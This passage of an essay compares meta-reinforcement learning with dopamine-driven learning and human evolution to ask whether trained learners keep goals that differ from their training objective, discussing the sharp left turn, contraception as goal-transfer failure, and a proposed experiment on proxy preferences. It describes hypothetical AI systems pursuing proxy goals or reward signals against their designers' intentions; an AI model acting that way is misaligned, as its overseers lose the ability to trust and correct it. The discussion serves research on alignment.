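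The model also explains the odd stimulation result. If a mouse goes left and then pokes the upper port, extra dopamine after the poke strengthens its tendency to poke that port when it lights up, which doesn't affect whether it goes left or right next time. Extra dopamine just after the left choice, however, strengthens its tendency to go left. In the lever experiment, the false signal came straight after the choice of lever, so the same mechanism could explain that result too.

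The main difference for the question about goals is what trains the cortex. In the DeepMind theory, reward trains it. In the rival model, the cortex learns from prediction, much as transformers do in algorithm distillation, and only the basal ganglia learn from reward. If the rival model is right, there is less reason to expect the cortex to have a goal of its own, and more reason to look for goals in the values that the basal ganglia attach to what the cortex predicts.

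Other experiments fit either model. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes mice that had trained extensively with two amounts of water. Their dopamine responses to amounts in between did not rise steadily with the amount, but were consistent with the mice judging which of the two familiar situations they were in. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes mice foraging at two sites, only one of which could give rewards at a time. Early in training, mice that had collected more rewards at a site tolerated more failures before leaving. After practice, earlier rewards mattered much less, which is sensible because the latest reward already proves that the site was active at that moment.

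A standard dopamine system that received these inferences as input would explain much of the data that the third and fourth simulations were meant to explain. The DeepMind theory adds an account of how an animal might come to make such inferences, but training on prediction is a serious alternative.

### Byrnes's steered optimiser

In the 2020 argument over whether such networks are learned optimisers, Steven Byrnes objected to the comparison with the brain and preferred to call the brain at this level a "steered optimizer".

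In Byrnes's account, the algorithm for learning, modelling the world and planning is there from the start, whereas in the usual account of learned optimisers, training happens to find an algorithm that plans. Byrnes's algorithm runs once, without resets, while the simple process described earlier changes its goals. *Asterisk*'s "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience" takes the same view and divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which consists mainly of the neocortex (the brain's large outer layer) and related structures, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards.

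Byrnes applies the usual account one level up, to evolution's search for the brain's algorithms. But he doubts that a powerful planner would emerge on its own within a lifetime. The game-playing program AlphaGo searched through possible moves because programmers built in a search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he treats learning within a human life as a case where the outer algorithm remains essential to how the system operates.

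The two accounts differ on what should happen when synapses stop changing. A meta-trained network keeps learning new tasks of a familiar kind, while a steered optimiser should lose much of its ability to learn because it stores what it learns in its connections. Hattori and colleagues' results in expert mice give some support to the first account, but the mice only had to learn which of two familiar spouts was currently better. A person who learns a language or gets to know a new colleague retains the knowledge for years, and neural activity alone is unlikely to preserve it. Both accounts could be right, but about different kinds of learning.

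The distinction also affects whether unintended goals persist. Frozen weights leave them in place, whereas a steering system can keep correcting the learner throughout its life, but only if the relevant rewards keep arriving. Byrnes gives the example of a writer who enjoys clever turns of phrase because they have won approval. The enjoyment may fade if the phrases stop impressing anyone, but a hermit writing a book might pursue them for years with nothing to correct the habit.

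### Three levels, two of them inside one life

Adding evolution to the DeepMind theory gives three levels:

| Level | What changes | Typical time | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | genes, which build the reward system | many generations | fitness |
| Dopamine-driven learning | synapses in the prefrontal network | days to years | errors in predicted reward |
| Prefrontal activity | patterns of firing | seconds to minutes | the procedure stored in the synapses |

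The simulations model only the lower two levels. The researchers chose the reward values themselves, such as 1 for juice, and the equations neither represent offspring nor explain why juice is rewarding. Even a perfect reproduction of all six animal results would therefore not show how well an animal's rewards track its fitness.

The comparison between meta-reinforcement learning and the brain depends on which process is taken as the outer loop. If it is evolution, the fast learner is the whole animal, including its dopamine system. If it is dopamine, the training objective is reward rather than fitness, and the fast learner is the activity of the prefrontal network. Goals could diverge from the training objective at either level, since evolution might have built rewards that no longer lead to fitness, or the prefrontal network might pursue something other than the rewards that trained it.

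### Whether addiction is a conflict of goals

Adam Scholl, who started the 2020 argument, wondered whether mental disorders might be cases of the second kind, and considered anorexia the clearest candidate because it sometimes kills. Another suggestion was addiction, in which a person may sincerely decide to stop, plan carefully to avoid the drug, and then take it anyway. Two processes in the same brain seem to steer capably towards different ends, one through deliberate plans and the other through trained responses.

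But the two inner levels may not disagree about addictive drugs, which act on the reward system itself. If a drug produces a large reward signal, dopamine-driven learning reinforces taking it, so a fast learner that seeks the drug is doing what its outer loop reinforces. The mismatch is then between these two levels and evolution. One participant in the 2020 discussion made much the same reply about drugs and pornography.

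In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes how a learning system can fit an agent's desires so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits the function's errors. Addiction seems to be an example of this over-fitting.

A better example of conflicting goals may be Byrnes's case of a person who never tries a drug they know would be intensely rewarding. They expect that it would make them want more, and they don't want to become someone who wants it. If they took the drug, the reward system would train them to take it again, so they plan to avoid it. Byrnes counts this as a typical alignment failure relative to the reward system, though most people would consider the choice sensible.

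Even this person might value the same things as their reward system but look further ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug gives a reward of 10 today and a loss of 1 on each of the next 100 days. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the future losses add up to about 9, so taking the drug comes out ahead by about 1. With a factor of 0.99, they add up to about 63, so taking it comes out behind by about 53. Two systems could therefore assign the same reward to each day and still favor different choices about the drug. Strictly, this is still a difference in objective, because the discount is part of what the outer loop increases, but it is a much smaller difference than valuing different things.

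Scholl wondered why such conflicts do not ruin people more often. Another participant argued that having a goal of one's own need not look like dysfunction, since someone who lives for chess or a political cause still has to eat, stay healthy and get on with other people, and so will seem well adjusted.

The experiments so far cannot settle whether the prefrontal network has goals that differ from its rewards. In nearly all of them, water, juice or food was the only thing worth working for. A direct test would train animals with a cue that always accompanied reward, block plasticity once they had mastered the task, and then separate the cue from the reward. If the animals kept working for the cue after it stopped bringing reward, that would suggest a goal built into the network, though the experimenter would still have to rule out that they expected the cue to bring reward.

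## How far the model matches evolution and human fitness

If evolution is the outer loop, people who use contraception are the standard example of learners whose goals differ from what the outer loop selected for. The strength of this example depends on how closely the parts of meta-reinforcement learning correspond to those of evolution and lifetime learning.

| | RL² | Evolution and humans |
|---|---|---|
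| What the learner observes | its reward, at every step | food, pain, status and other cues, never fitness |
| What the outer loop responds to | the reward that follows each action | survival and reproduction |
| What the outer loop changes | the weights of one network | how common each gene is in a population |
| What changes within a lifetime | activations | activity and synapses |
| What remains afterwards | nothing, because the activations reset | whatever other people have learned from the person |

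### Fitness is not an input

The most important difference for the question about goals is what the learner observes. An RL² network needs its reward input to play well, but animals receive nothing comparable. Their fitness depends partly on descendants born after their death, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that they can never observe these descendants. Biologists only defined inclusive fitness, the version that counts relatives, in 1964.

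Hubinger and colleagues argue that building fitness into a brain as a goal would take a lot of specification. Early humans could not infer from what they saw or heard that DNA exists, or how their actions affected its spread, so the genome would have had to supply a model of all this in advance. A goal such as food takes much less specification because people can see, smell and taste food directly.

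An RL² network receives its reward as an input, so it could come to pursue that input. Ancestral humans had no such reading of their fitness to pursue. The fact that people don't pursue fitness is therefore weak evidence about whether networks with a reward input will pursue reward. It is better evidence about networks without one, which have to rely on whatever cues accompanied reward in training.

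### Feedback, populations and memory

Selection also gets little information from each life. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information for millions or billions of decisions.

The difference between step-by-step reward and a single score at the end of a lifetime is a matter of degree, and depends on which algorithm trains the network. Suppose a lifetime consists of 100 unrelated choices, each of which earns a coin half the time. If the outer loop credits each choice with only its own coin, the variance of that credit is 0.25. If it credits each choice with the lifetime total, the variance is 25, and it needs 100 times as many lifetimes to measure the effect of one choice equally well. The basic RL² update credits a choice with all the reward that follows it, which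 averages about half the coins, so it needs about 50 times as many. Actor-critic methods, which predict later reward, can come much closer to the first case.

A training run produces one network, whereas natural selection produces a population whose members differ. For example, some people badly want children and others want none. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 bandit players from different random starts. Together, these players resemble a population more closely than any single network does, although they never competed with one another or exchanged weights.

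The model also reverses the human proportion of inherited to learned information. The slot-machine network of Wang and colleagues had 48 memory units, with about 10,000 weights and about 100 changing activations, so the outer loop set about a hundred times as many values as could change during a lifetime. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* puts the human genome at less than a gigabyte and the neocortex at over 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes concedes that a count of synapses overstates how much a brain stores, but still concludes that people learn nearly everything they know. They have to, because the genome is so small. A network that starts with a lot of information already in its weights has less to gain from learning, as with the transformers that memorised unchanging labels.

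Those synapses keep changing for decades, so a human life is more like a whole training run than 100 pulls on a slot machine. The genome supplies a learning rule and a reward system, and the rest develops from there. A closer counterpart in machine learning is an outer loop that chooses a learner's reward.

### Why selection would favour drives over fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem. Take an agent A with a fixed learning algorithm, a set R of reward functions that it could use, and a distribution P of environments it might be born into. The best reward function is

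r* = the r in R that maximises E over environments M ~ P [ E over lives h of A in M, learning from r ( F(h) ) ],

where h is everything that happens in one life and F(h) is the fitness that results. This has the same two levels as the RL² objective J(θ), but the search varies a reward function instead of the weights, and the learner never receives F. One member of R is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the learner exactly when its fitness goes up. So r* can't do worse than the fitness-based reward, but it might do better.

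It did much better in an experiment that Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid whose rows were dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

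r = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards novelty.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. It planned carefully, but its model of the world used only its current observation, so it could not account for having already checked a corridor. The model kept predicting food where the bird had eaten before, and the bird got stuck. The novelty reward compensated for this by making the bird search the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong.

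In the 2009 experiment, only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The most successful penalty was small, at 0.04 per step, because agents with a much larger one spent too much time drinking. The agents still had to learn where the food and water were, which differed between lives.

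These results depend on the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave the bird a clear view of the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching a worm could require planning eight steps ahead. For a bird that planned at least that far, no other reward could improve on the fitness-based one. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward was. For birds that planned ahead but fewer than eight steps, the novelty reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people: an agent that fully understood the world would do best by wanting descendants, but one with less understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

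A reward that differs from fitness may therefore be the best one the outer loop could have given that learner. But it is best only for the environments in P. Suppose worms began to reappear at once in the same place. The bird could now stay there and eat at every step, but its reward would be only 0.147 per step, because repeating an action has no novelty. A tour that repeated each action every ten steps would give it about 0.89, so the bird would leave an endless supply of worms to explore, even if it knew exactly where they were.

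Singh and colleagues found their rewards by testing many candidates. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) instead describes a simulation in which rewards evolve through birth and death. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. When food was scarcer and occasionally moved around, smaller rewards for movement evolved. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. This suggests that selection shapes a drive precisely only if the drive makes enough difference to survival and reproduction, so some drives may never have matched fitness closely.

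### Three ways for people to miss fitness

Three things could explain why someone's behaviour leads to fewer descendants than it could. The person may want descendants but have false beliefs about how to get them, like a couple who rely on a useless fertility remedy. The surroundings may have changed so that a drive that used to raise fitness no longer does. Or the person may have a goal that differed from fitness even in ancestral surroundings, though pursuing it there usually had the same result. The last two often occur together, since a change in surroundings can expose a difference between the goal and fitness that already existed. We can test for a mistaken belief by telling the person the facts and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

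**Contraception.** Most people who use contraception know what it does, so mistaken belief doesn't explain why they use it. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, writes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. Modern methods are far more reliable, which makes it easier to have sex without having children. A commenter on the essay puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and notes that many developed countries are below 2.1. In the 1960s the world figure was about five.

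Falling birth rates alone don't prove that people are sacrificing fitness, because far more children now survive to adulthood, and parents with fewer children can invest more in each one, which might lead to more grandchildren. But many couples who could comfortably raise another child choose not to, and it is hard to explain all of these choices as a strategy for having more descendants.

A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads people to soft drinks, mainly because their surroundings have changed. Artificial sweeteners are better evidence that the goal is the taste itself, because people buy them knowing that they contain almost no energy, and often for that reason. The effect on fitness may be small, however, since much of the harm from a poor diet comes after people have had their children.

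Caring for relatives is part of fitness. A child shares half of a parent's genes by descent and a niece a quarter, so a childless aunt's help would have to lead to two extra nieces or nephews to match one child of her own. Few aunts and uncles have that much effect. People also love unrelated adopted children, which suggests that parental love responds more to closeness and shared daily life than to shared genes. In ancestral conditions, the children someone raised were usually relatives.

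In many societies without modern contraception, men of high status had more surviving children than other men. In rich countries, men with higher incomes often have somewhat more children, partly because fewer of them remain childless, but women with more education have often had fewer. Even if status still predicts the number of children in some groups, this doesn't show that people seek status in order to have children, because people who wanted only status would produce the same correlation.

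Choices where fitness conflicts with other goals are more informative. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a published dialogue between Cannell and a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, the critic observes that few men show much interest in donating sperm, although it would be an easy way to have many genetic children. Cannell replies that some men go to great lengths to donate, unpaid, and that a few have even committed crimes to do so. TekhneMakre agrees that these men, and women who choose to have a dozen children, are pursuing something close to fitness, but considers such people very rare. Both rely on familiar cases rather than survey data, but the rarity is hard to dispute, since sperm banks could charge donors if most men valued fitness above all.

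### Humans as a failure of goal transfer

Hubinger and colleagues offer the human case only as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof" that a goal can fail to transfer.

In a passage quoted in the dialogue, Nate Soares argues that selecting apes for fitness did not make humans reason about how to maximise it. When people become able to reason that way, he says, they "invent condoms" instead. He expects something similar with AI, whose abilities would suddenly extend to new domains while its good behaviour would not. He calls this the sharp left turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training with human evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

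One objection is that evolution has no goals for anyone to inherit. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises this objection and shows how to restate the argument without such goals. In the restated version, evolution works like a loss function (the score that training reduces), humans don't try to reduce that score, and so AIs won't try to reduce theirs. TekhneMakre similarly conceded during the dialogue that it makes little sense to say evolution has a utility function. TekhneMakre's revised claim is that a process that selected very hard for one thing produced an optimiser that tries to do something else.

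The restated argument avoids the objection, but it still takes a large step from one case to a general rule. Meta-reinforcement learning supports the modest conclusion, because several different goals can agree on the training tasks, and a network with any of them can maximize J(θ). It gives less support to the stronger conclusion, because humans had no reading of their own fitness to pursue. A network that sees its reward might depart from its designers' intentions by following that signal too closely, which is a different problem from the one that condoms illustrate.

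### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Cannell considers humans a success. He estimates that, measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. Intelligence could have caused species to stop reproducing and die out, but nobody has found the ruins of any such species. He considers it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because that happens in most species and selection depends on it. In the dialogue he adds that a population can do well by the outer measure even when nearly every member is pursuing something else.

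TekhneMakre objects that selection increases a gene's frequency relative to its rivals, not its total number of copies. The example given is a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone in proportion to how common it is. To use invented numbers, carriers might have 10% more offspring than other individuals, while the gene reduces everyone's offspring by up to 20% as it spreads. If the gene starts in 1% of a stable population, it reaches 99% in about 97 generations, and the population is then shrinking by about 12% per generation. An outer loop that increased an average like J would select against this gene from the start, because the average falls as soon as the gene begins to spread.

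Cannell replies that a measure which counts this as a success must be wrong, because it would also count a gene as successful if it cut a species from a million members to ten, as long as all ten carried it. He adds that selection among larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre answers that selection between species is far weaker than selection among genes within a species, and that selection within species shaped most of human design.

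TekhneMakre has the better account of how selection works, but Cannell's figures show that the human population grew enormously even though human drives differ from fitness, and even after people had moved far from ancestral conditions. Anyone who expects a mismatch in goals to bring the outer measure quickly to zero has to explain this growth.

The experiments with trained agents show that a high score, which Cannell's argument relies on, can't establish that the goal transferred. The CoinRun agent also scored very well as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level, as we would expect from an agent pursuing a good proxy. TekhneMakre makes a related point, arguing that people developed technology for their own reasons and that population growth was a side effect. On this view, we should look at what people do once they have the power to choose, and birth rates have fallen as that power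 has grown.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Byrnes accepts that humans evolved through a two-level process but doubts that engineers will build human-level AI the same way. His version of the evolution analogy makes three claims: people run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so nobody understands the result; and the inner algorithm then works without the outer one. He expects at most two of these to hold.

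Byrnes prefers to compare evolution with engineers, the genome with the code they write, learning within a life with training, and an adult with the trained system. His main reason is that people have designed every well-known learning algorithm themselves. Automated search is best for finding programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are fairly simple in principle but take a lot of compute. If each trial of a new learner took months, an outer search would get only a few dozen bits of information in a reasonable time, enough to tune some settings but not to invent a learning algorithm.

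Byrnes described meta-learning research as mostly tuning adjustable parts of algorithms that people had designed. RL² doesn't fit this description, because its designers did not write the fast learner's procedure. Other researchers had to work out afterwards what the learner keeps track of. RL² has all three parts of the analogy on a small scale. Byrnes's argument about time is more persuasive for learners that must build a whole understanding of the world, since 20,000 lifetimes at the slot machines take little computation and 20,000 human childhoods would take a great deal. But training on lifetime reward now starts from language models that already know a lot, which avoids much of this computation. Byrnes discussed the possibility of such a learner, with GPT-3 as a partial example. He called it the most likely way for the evolution analogy to hold, but still considered it improbable.

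Quintin Pope also thinks that learning within a life is the better comparison. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through the learning process and the reward system. Once we know these and a person's surroundings, knowing about evolution doesn't help us further predict what that person will value. We also have billions of human lives to study, but only one evolution of humans. People's values often look like what we would expect from their experience; for example, someone who grew up loving dogs generally goes on wanting dogs to exist.

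Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that selection shifts traits only slightly in each generation, while nearly everything an individual learned used to be lost at death. He argues that this unusual arrangement led to the sudden growth in human abilities once people could pass on more of what they had learned. To repeat that growth, in his view, AI developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

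RL² reverses this balance, since in the slot-machine experiment the outer loop learned from two million pulls and the fast learner from 100. The outer loop also uses reward to adjust weights, much as dopamine adjusts synapses, so in this respect it is closer to learning within a lifetime than to natural selection. If Pope is right, the most relevant human evidence is whether people pursue the rewards that trained their brains, and the existing experiments do not settle that.

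Still, Pope's argument doesn't make the outer loop irrelevant. In a frozen RL² network, too, the outer loop affects behaviour only through the weights it produced, but we need to know how the network was trained to explain why it responds to some cues and not others. Similarly, a highly intelligent snake raised in a human family would probably not develop human values, because it would have inherited a different reward system.

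### An experiment closer to the human case

The simplest way to bring meta-reinforcement learning closer to the human case would be to hide the reward from the agents, give them cues that usually go with it, and change the environment after training so that the cues no longer do. The experiment would then focus on agents with no reward input, which Hubinger proposed only for comparison.

Suppose a network eats 100 meals per lifetime and chooses between sweet and plain food at each one. Plain food always provides half a unit of energy. Sweet food provides one unit in 95% of training lifetimes and nothing in the rest. The outer loop trains the network to increase total energy, but the network observes only taste, so it can't learn within a lifetime whether sweet food provides energy. The best policy is to eat sweet food every time, for an average of 95 units per lifetime.

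With a feeling of hunger that reveals after the tenth meal whether the food was nourishing, the ideal network switches to plain food if sweet food turns out to be empty. Its average rises to 97.25 units, a gain of only about 2%. If sweet food were empty in one lifetime in 1,000, the gain would be 0.045 units out of 100, and the outer loop might never find the switching strategy. The network would then have a fixed taste for sweetness, like the built-in habits of the bandit players, even though it could have used its hunger signal to correct that taste.

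After training, the experimenter would freeze the weights and remove the energy from all sweet food. A network that kept eating it might have a goal other than energy, or it might not have detected the change. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a way to inform the network, as one could tell a person that a sweetener has no calories. During training, a label could truthfully mark energy-free foods of many other flavours, but never sweet ones. Once the network reliably avoided labelled food, the experimenter would label the sweet food. A network that used labels to find energy should switch to plain food. One that kept choosing sweet food would resemble a person who reads the packet and buys the sweetener anyway. But it might instead have learned that labels don't apply to sweet food, so the test would need several kinds of evidence besides the label.

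To include the remaining differences, the experimenter could also replace gradient updates with births and deaths in a population, as in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, and let each learner change its own weights during life using an inherited reward function. If networks trained by gradient updates and by selection kept their preference for sweetness equally often, hiding the reward would probably affect their goals more than the choice of outer loop.
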